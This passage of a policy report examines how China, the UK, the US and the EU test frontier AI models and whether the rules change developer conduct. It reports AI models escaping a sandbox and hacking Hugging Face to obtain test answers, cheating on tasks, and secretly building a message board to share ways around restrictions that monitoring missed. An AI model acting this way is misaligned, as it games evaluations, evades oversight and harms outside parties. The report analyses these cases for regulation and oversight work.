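Of the regimes in the table, only China's has a numerical pass mark, but its test mostly assesses the content of a model's output. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's size. The Measures exempt research and internal use that involves no service to the public in China, so a company that only publishes a model's weights may not have to file.

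The technical document TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out the test. The provider assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy. The assessment then has three main parts:

- **Acceptable answers.** Human reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
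- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.
- **Excessive refusals.** It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, such as harmless ones about Chinese politics or history.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and follows the same approach.

This is a decent statistical test. With 1,000 questions, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 92% would fail by chance only about 1% of the time, and one whose true rate is 88% would pass about 3% of the time. The limit on refusals also prevents the easiest way to cheat, building a model that refuses everything. The weakness is that providers write the question bank themselves, although officials also ask models questions before approving them.

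The test barely covers the dangers that the EU's Code prioritizes. A model that could take over a company's network could still pass, because the test does not check for that ability. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no pass mark.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

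The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and developers give it access voluntarily. Its results have still influenced policy, as when the National Cyber Security Centre issued advice after the Zero Energy tests.

A developer risks less by cooperating with a tester that cannot fine it. That may help explain why the Institute has been able to test models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Companies have more reason to refuse this kind of access than any other, though it is what a regulator most needs. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

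### The US centre and its comparisons of Chinese models

The American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

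CAISI also publishes comparisons of Chinese and American models, which it can do without the developer's help when the weights are public. In April 2026, for example, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and combined the results into one capability score, Digital Today reported. It then compared that score with those of the best publicly released American models over time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed the model about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

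V4 Pro also scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's scale works like a chess rating. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, as NIST explains in its comparison for a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The formula is

odds ratio = 10^(d / 400)

where d is the difference in points. For a difference of 200, the ratio is about 3.2. On a task that Kimi K2.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 76% of the time.

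The eight-month figure covers publicly released models, so it would leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners that April. The lag between the two countries' best models was therefore probably longer. The figure is also an average over several fields, so a model eight months behind overall could be less far behind in one dangerous field.

Some of the scores are based on little evidence. CAISI based Kimi K3's cyber score on a single 41-task benchmark, ExploitBench, and warned that the margin of error was wider than for other models. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. This is roughly 110 points on CAISI's scale, more than half the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. GPT-6 Astra's results suggested that ExploitBench may also be contaminated.

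The V4 Pro evaluation does not appear to have led to any decision or agency action, and no US rule bases a duty, ban or export control on the eight-month figure. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, had a clearer policy message. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that security flaws and censorship in the models might endanger developers, consumers and national security. It also counted low adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings, although adoption does not measure a model's safety or capability. An agency that compares its own country's companies with their foreign rivals has an interest in the outcome, so its results are more useful to other governments when it releases more of its tasks and transcripts.

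The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements for American models, and outsiders can see little of them. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell which result would count as a failure. At the end of September, six companies signed a four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have until 31 December to hire the auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

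### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would turn these arrangements into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what counts as a model failing.

| Proposal | Who tests | How a model would fail |
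|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government finds it dangerous; there is no binding federal safety standard to miss |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator does not approve it for release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the company | It misses a government safety standard, or the Commerce Secretary judges it unacceptably dangerous |

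None of these descriptions includes a benchmark or a score, so the regulator would have to define failure later. MONITOR and FRONTIER would differ when the tests on a new model are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4 in biology. Under MONITOR the company would have to wait, because it couldn't release the model without approval. Under FRONTIER it could presumably release the model unless the government made a case for blocking it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

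The SAFE AI Act would require companies to test models before using them internally and again before release. Its sponsors also want emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The Zero Energy range went from unsolved to solved within months, so standards that took 18 months would have to be written for models very different from today's.

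The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Benchmarks would matter most here, because a limit on growth needs a unit of measurement. If the limit were 100 points on CAISI's scale in six months, a 41-task benchmark, with its margin of about 110 points, could not establish whether a company had exceeded it. The provision also allows limits on inputs such as compute, which would be much easier to enforce.

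None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Benchmarks as a condition of scope

The EU's regime is the only one of these that names benchmarks as a way to decide which models carry extra duties. California, New York and South Korea decide this by compute, sometimes with revenue, and consider test results only afterwards. China uses test results to decide whether a service may launch, but every covered service takes the test. The UK and US institutes have no legal category of covered models to define.

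The EU's choice lets it regulate a strong model trained with little compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, outscored Llama 3.1 405B after training with about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold. The Commission could designate a model based on results like these, but California could not, however alarming they were. Most of SB 53 would also not apply to a developer with little revenue, even if its model exceeded the compute threshold.

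Using test scores to decide which models a law covers creates uncertainty for companies and extra work for the regulator. A developer in California can use its planned compute and last year's revenue to tell before training whether the law will apply. A provider in the EU whose model falls below 10^25 FLOP can't be sure, because the Commission has no official test. Basing scope on scores also gives providers a reason to score low. In California a low score can't take a model out of the law, though it can keep the model under the developer's own thresholds. China's rule creates the opposite incentive, to make a model look as well behaved as possible.

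The EU has limited these drawbacks by using compute as the default criterion and benchmarks as a fallback. This approach is sensible, but without an official test, companies already face uncertainty while the regulator gets only part of the benefit.

California may have to make the same choice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can know early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. Benchmarks allow reasonably good outside verification but give developers poor early notice.

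## Whether the rules have changed what developers do and reduced risk

Rules that rely on test results can fail in three ways: developers may not produce the required documents, they may produce them but change nothing else, or they may change what they do without making anyone safer. The evidence is strongest on whether developers produce the documents and weakest on whether the rules reduce harm.

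| Question | Best answer in December 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers produce what the rules ask for? | Often, but with little detail | Fairly good for public documents, very poor for confidential ones |
| Have the rules changed their conduct? | Probably yes for training-data summaries, unclear for safety practices | Moderate for the summaries, weak for the rest |
| Is there less harm? | Nobody can tell yet | Very weak |

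### What developers have produced

The earliest large check examined voluntary commitments rather than laws. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight such commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

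Companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. The companies had mostly not promised to publish their security measures, and a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that the commitment made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents too, and the EU's Code of Practice later required its signatories to have them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would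 accept, which the Code requires signatories to do before they test.

Two broader indices come out regularly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which made several indicators stricter and added new companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

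According to the findings on evaluations, companies tested their flagship models extensively but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers of the benchmark scores could not rule out contamination.

The other index is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and its indicators reflect this. A company earns credit for having a strategy against existential risk, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, none of which the AI Act requires.

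| Study | Made by | Highest and lowest | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Public proof of keeping a promise |
| Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI, a non-profit, using criteria based partly on a co-author's earlier work | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Specific written commitments, whether or not the company keeps them |
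| Wan and colleagues | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 | Public disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | A campaigning non-profit with outside graders | Anthropic 2.66, Mistral 0.33 (an A is 4.0) | Disclosure, survey answers and the graders' judgement |

A company can score well in one of these studies and badly in another. IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest in that index's history, but was among the 11 companies that scored zero for model weight security. None of the four studies grades the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office, because outsiders don't receive them.

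#### Training-data summaries

The AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training content, using the AI Office's template. This duty has little to do with capability tests, but anyone can count the published summaries, so they give the best record so far of how developers respond to a rule with a deadline.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, has searched for these summaries several times:

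| Date of count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Four providers had published any | Not reported |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | About 20 |
| September 2026 or later | 80 | 46 |

The March figure comes from the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), the August figures from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

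The number of summaries doubled after August, but the share of models with one did not rise. It was 66% in August (39 of 59) and 63% in the later count (80 of 126). Both shares are rough because one summary can cover a family of models and the list of missing summaries is preliminary. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot AI appears in the later count, so the true share may be lower.

The summaries of training data that developers have published are mediocre. The AI Accountability Lab grades OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 C and D+. The best grades go to small European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. In August, the Lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and that none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. A newspaper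 therefore can't tell from a summary whether a company used its articles. The grades reflect the Lab's reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient, but the official template explicitly asks for the websites.

#### A disputed case under California's law

Checking compliance with California's SB 53 means comparing a release with the developer's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards against deception and sabotage. The framework requires these safeguards for models with high cyber capability, a threshold that GPT-5.3-Codex crossed. OpenAI answered that they apply only if the model can also operate on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The state Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed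 to enforcing California's laws.

OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate that kind of autonomy, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a condition the company can't measure well, and they might never apply.

In a similar clause, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new" capabilities. In February its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. No independent body can decide before a release whether an increase that large meets the condition.

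### Whether the rules caused a change

The training-data summaries come closest to a before-and-after test. The wording of the duty to publish them did not change when it became enforceable in August 2026, so the threat of fines probably contributed to any change in developers' conduct around that date.

Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no training data summaries in March 2026. All three have since published some. A personal blog, *EU AI Act training transparency*, offers a more innocent explanation for missing summaries. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, so whether a developer has filed depends largely on whether it has released a new model.

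That explains only some of the increase. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when the duty already applied, but the model had no summary in March and has one now. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that providers were buying time until enforcement began. Google's timing is consistent with that, and so is the change among Chinese developers. In early August the Lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. The later count includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Between those dates, the Commission had written to more than 30 companies about copyright.

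#### Practices that came before the law

Safety practices are much harder to credit to the rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first company safety framework to September 2023, nearly a year before the AI Act entered into force. By July 2025, enough practices existed for *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to compare them with the Code's measures.

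In the United States, this overlap seems to have helped the laws pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things". If she is right, companies could comply almost perfectly with SB 53 without changing what they do.

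A law like this could still be worth having if it stopped companies from abandoning good practices later, but the evidence on that is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But the first four also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

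The rules may even have contributed to this, because SB 53 gives a company a reason to delete any promise it might not keep. But competition is enough to explain it, and some companies now say that whether they pause depends on what their rivals do. The published record is not enough to separate the two causes.

Customers and researchers also put pressure on developers. The three highest scorers in the Transparency Index sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. When the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, although no law required it. A rise in disclosure after a law takes effect could therefore come from the law or from this other pressure.

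#### Signatories and non-signatories

Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that didn't, but this is weak evidence that the Code had an effect. They finished scoring before October 2025, within about two months of when the signatory list was published, and most of the gap came from information such as usage policies. With so few companies, IBM's score of 95 alone could raise the signatories' average by several points.

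The gap is bigger on the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, which signed the whole Code, average 1.82 on the index's scale. Meta and the three Chinese companies, which were not on the list of signatories, average 0.89. xAI, which signed one chapter, has 0.65. Mistral came last of all nine companies even though it signed, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after refusing to. The comparison is partly circular, because signing the Code raises a company's score. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those with strong safety teams had the least to change.

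#### Costs and the European objection

Critics claim that the rules are expensive and that they do not make anyone safer. When Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on those models. He cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication* reproduces his statement.

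The critics are right that fixed costs burden small companies most. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 1.9% for one with $100 million. The Code does not require such a trial, but outside evaluations and the staff to run them also cost roughly the same whatever the company's size. These costs would be a much heavier burden for a European start-up that trains one model above 10^25 FLOP than for OpenAI.

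However, most European companies will never train such a model. Those that develop other general-purpose models have only the lower tier's duties, and companies that just use someone else's model have none of these duties. The training summaries suggest that the lower tier is manageable for small developers, since some of the smallest European projects wrote the best ones. But these projects are not quite a fair test, because they use open data and have few secrets to protect, whereas a commercial developer may lose an advantage or invite a lawsuit by naming its sources.

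Companies sometimes respond to regulation by holding products back. For example, Meta did not license the image-reading versions of its 2024 Llama 3.2 models to people or companies based in the EU. But Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection law, so the episode is weak evidence of the AI Act's effect. To count a late release as a drawback of the Act, one would need to know that the company would otherwise have launched in Europe at once, and whether it used the delay to fix anything.

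Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is the critics' best example on safety because it bears the burden of the rules and has the worst grade. But the index stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began. It shows only that, in the graders' judgment, a year of unenforced duties was not enough to make Mistral a safe developer. It does not show that the rules have no effect.

### The Hugging Face incident

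In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

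#### What earlier tests had shown

Tests had already given reason for concern about both skill and behaviour. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose family OpenAI rated High for cyber capability. The other was unreleased and more powerful, so no published rating covered it. METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). But a skill score and a cheating rate, measured separately, don't predict how a model will behave when breaking out is the easiest way to get a high score.

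OpenAI also had a more direct warning. In August two of its staff said at a security conference that copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a message board and used it to share ways around the restrictions. OpenAI removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, stresses that the monitoring system designed to catch such behaviour had not detected it. OpenAI found the board only through an unrelated outage.

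OpenAI has also said that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have known that its agents were breaking rules inside the company without knowing that they had attacked anyone outside it. OpenAI needed working alarms and a reason to stop the test after the first warning, and a better benchmark score would not have helped much.

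#### What the rules required

The most relevant duty is Article 55's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside this duty. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. This argument is strong for the unreleased model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe at the time. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

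American state law was no clearer. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and Arnold and Llerena apply it to this case. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. That category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not escape. It is less clear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find, and whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't answer such questions without an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

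Older laws fitted better. The EU and the UK require personal data breaches to be reported whether or not a human caused them, as HSF Kramer explains. A coalition of US state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI under consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

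#### How the EU learned of it

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But on 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). Benifei may not have known about these briefings. The officials did not say how long before publication the companies had informed them, and a few hours' notice would hardly count as supervision.

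The speed of reporting is more doubtful in a related case. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages on it. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Even a gap of several months would not prove a breach, because the Code's deadlines start when a company learns of its model's involvement. That rule is reasonable, but it gives companies with poor monitoring more time to report.

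#### Failure of the rules, or rules not yet enforced

One reading is that the rules failed. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that signatories were expected to comply with the Code from August 2025, so OpenAI had almost a year to prepare. OpenAI had a framework, a system card and a rating for one of the models, but none of these stopped the break-in or ensured that an official heard about the warning signs.

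On the other reading, this incident is a poor test of the rules because nobody had yet tried enforcing them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The second reading is a good defence of the Commission but not of the Act. If Article 2(8) does exclude testing before release, that gap remains after August, and fines cannot close it. Companies run their riskiest tests on their newest models, which are the ones least likely to be on the market. Good testing practice can add to the danger, since under the Code evaluators should have the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. The rules give a lot of guidance on how to bring out a model's full hacking ability, and they would be safer if they gave as much on how to contain it during the test.

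Neither reading shows whether the rules have made harm more or less common. Three companies disclosed such incidents within weeks of one another, but the first disclosure may have led the others to check their records, and there is no earlier count to compare with.

### Studies that could answer these questions

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. Without such reports, outsiders can't separate the effect of a commitment from what would have happened anyway. Laws raise the same problem, which several kinds of study could help address.

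**Comparisons across legal boundaries.** Because of its transition period, the AI Act treats a model released in July 2025 differently from one released a month later. Researchers could compare what the same company publishes about its older and newer models. They could also compare models trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and those trained with slightly less. If 80% of models just above that threshold had outside testing and only 30% of those just below did, the law would be the likely reason. A weakness of the second comparison is that providers' compute estimates may be off by 30%, and providers can partly choose which side of the threshold they are on. Companies with a model above the threshold may also test their smaller models the same way out of habit.

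The AI Office could run blind retests of scores drawn at random from Model Reports, with someone repeating each test under the same settings without knowing the provider's result. If one score in ten were seriously wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one bad score 96% of the time. The direction of the errors would also be informative, because honest mistakes should fall on both sides. If 16 retests differed from the reported score and the reported score favoured the provider in 14 of them, chance would be a poor explanation. With errors equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The study would need the capacity to verify evaluation results and compute figures, which is requested in the open letter to EU leaders in Uuk's newsletter.

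A regulator could use decision logs to count how often tests change companies' plans. Before seeing a model's test results, a company would record whether it plans to release the model, when, and with which safeguards. Afterwards it would record what it did and the reason for any change, such as a test, a legal duty, an incident or a customer. If none of 50 logged decisions changed because of a test, the true rate would probably be below 6%, and the tests would look like a formality. Companies might game the log by entering a reckless plan and then "improving" it, so an auditor would have to compare the log with internal messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should judge companies against outside standards as well as their own claims, because a company that claims almost nothing will always pass. Decision logs have the same limitation, because they would show why a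 company changed its plan but not whether the new plan was safe.

**Incident rates by tier.** Comparing the tiers requires incidents per hour of use, because the most capable models also do the most work and raw counts would mislead. Suppose upper-tier models cause 12 serious incidents in 3 million hours of agent work, and lower-tier models cause 3 in 300,000 hours. The upper tier has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 4 per million hours compared with 10. Providers would have to report hours of use as well as incidents. Only providers of upper-tier models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so researchers would also need reports from the victims, as Hugging Face provided in July.

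For years, there would be too few incidents to show reliably whether risk had fallen. If incidents fell from 12 one year to 6 the next, with the same amount of use, a change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. A fall from 40 to 20 would be convincing. Better reporting would also raise the count at first, so a regulator that judged its success by the raw count would have a reason to discourage reports.

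While incidents are rare, independently investigating each one will reveal more than statistics. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could establish who knew about the message board, why the test continued, and whether any duty under the Code influenced those decisions. Most of what the public now knows about the incident comes from the two companies involved.
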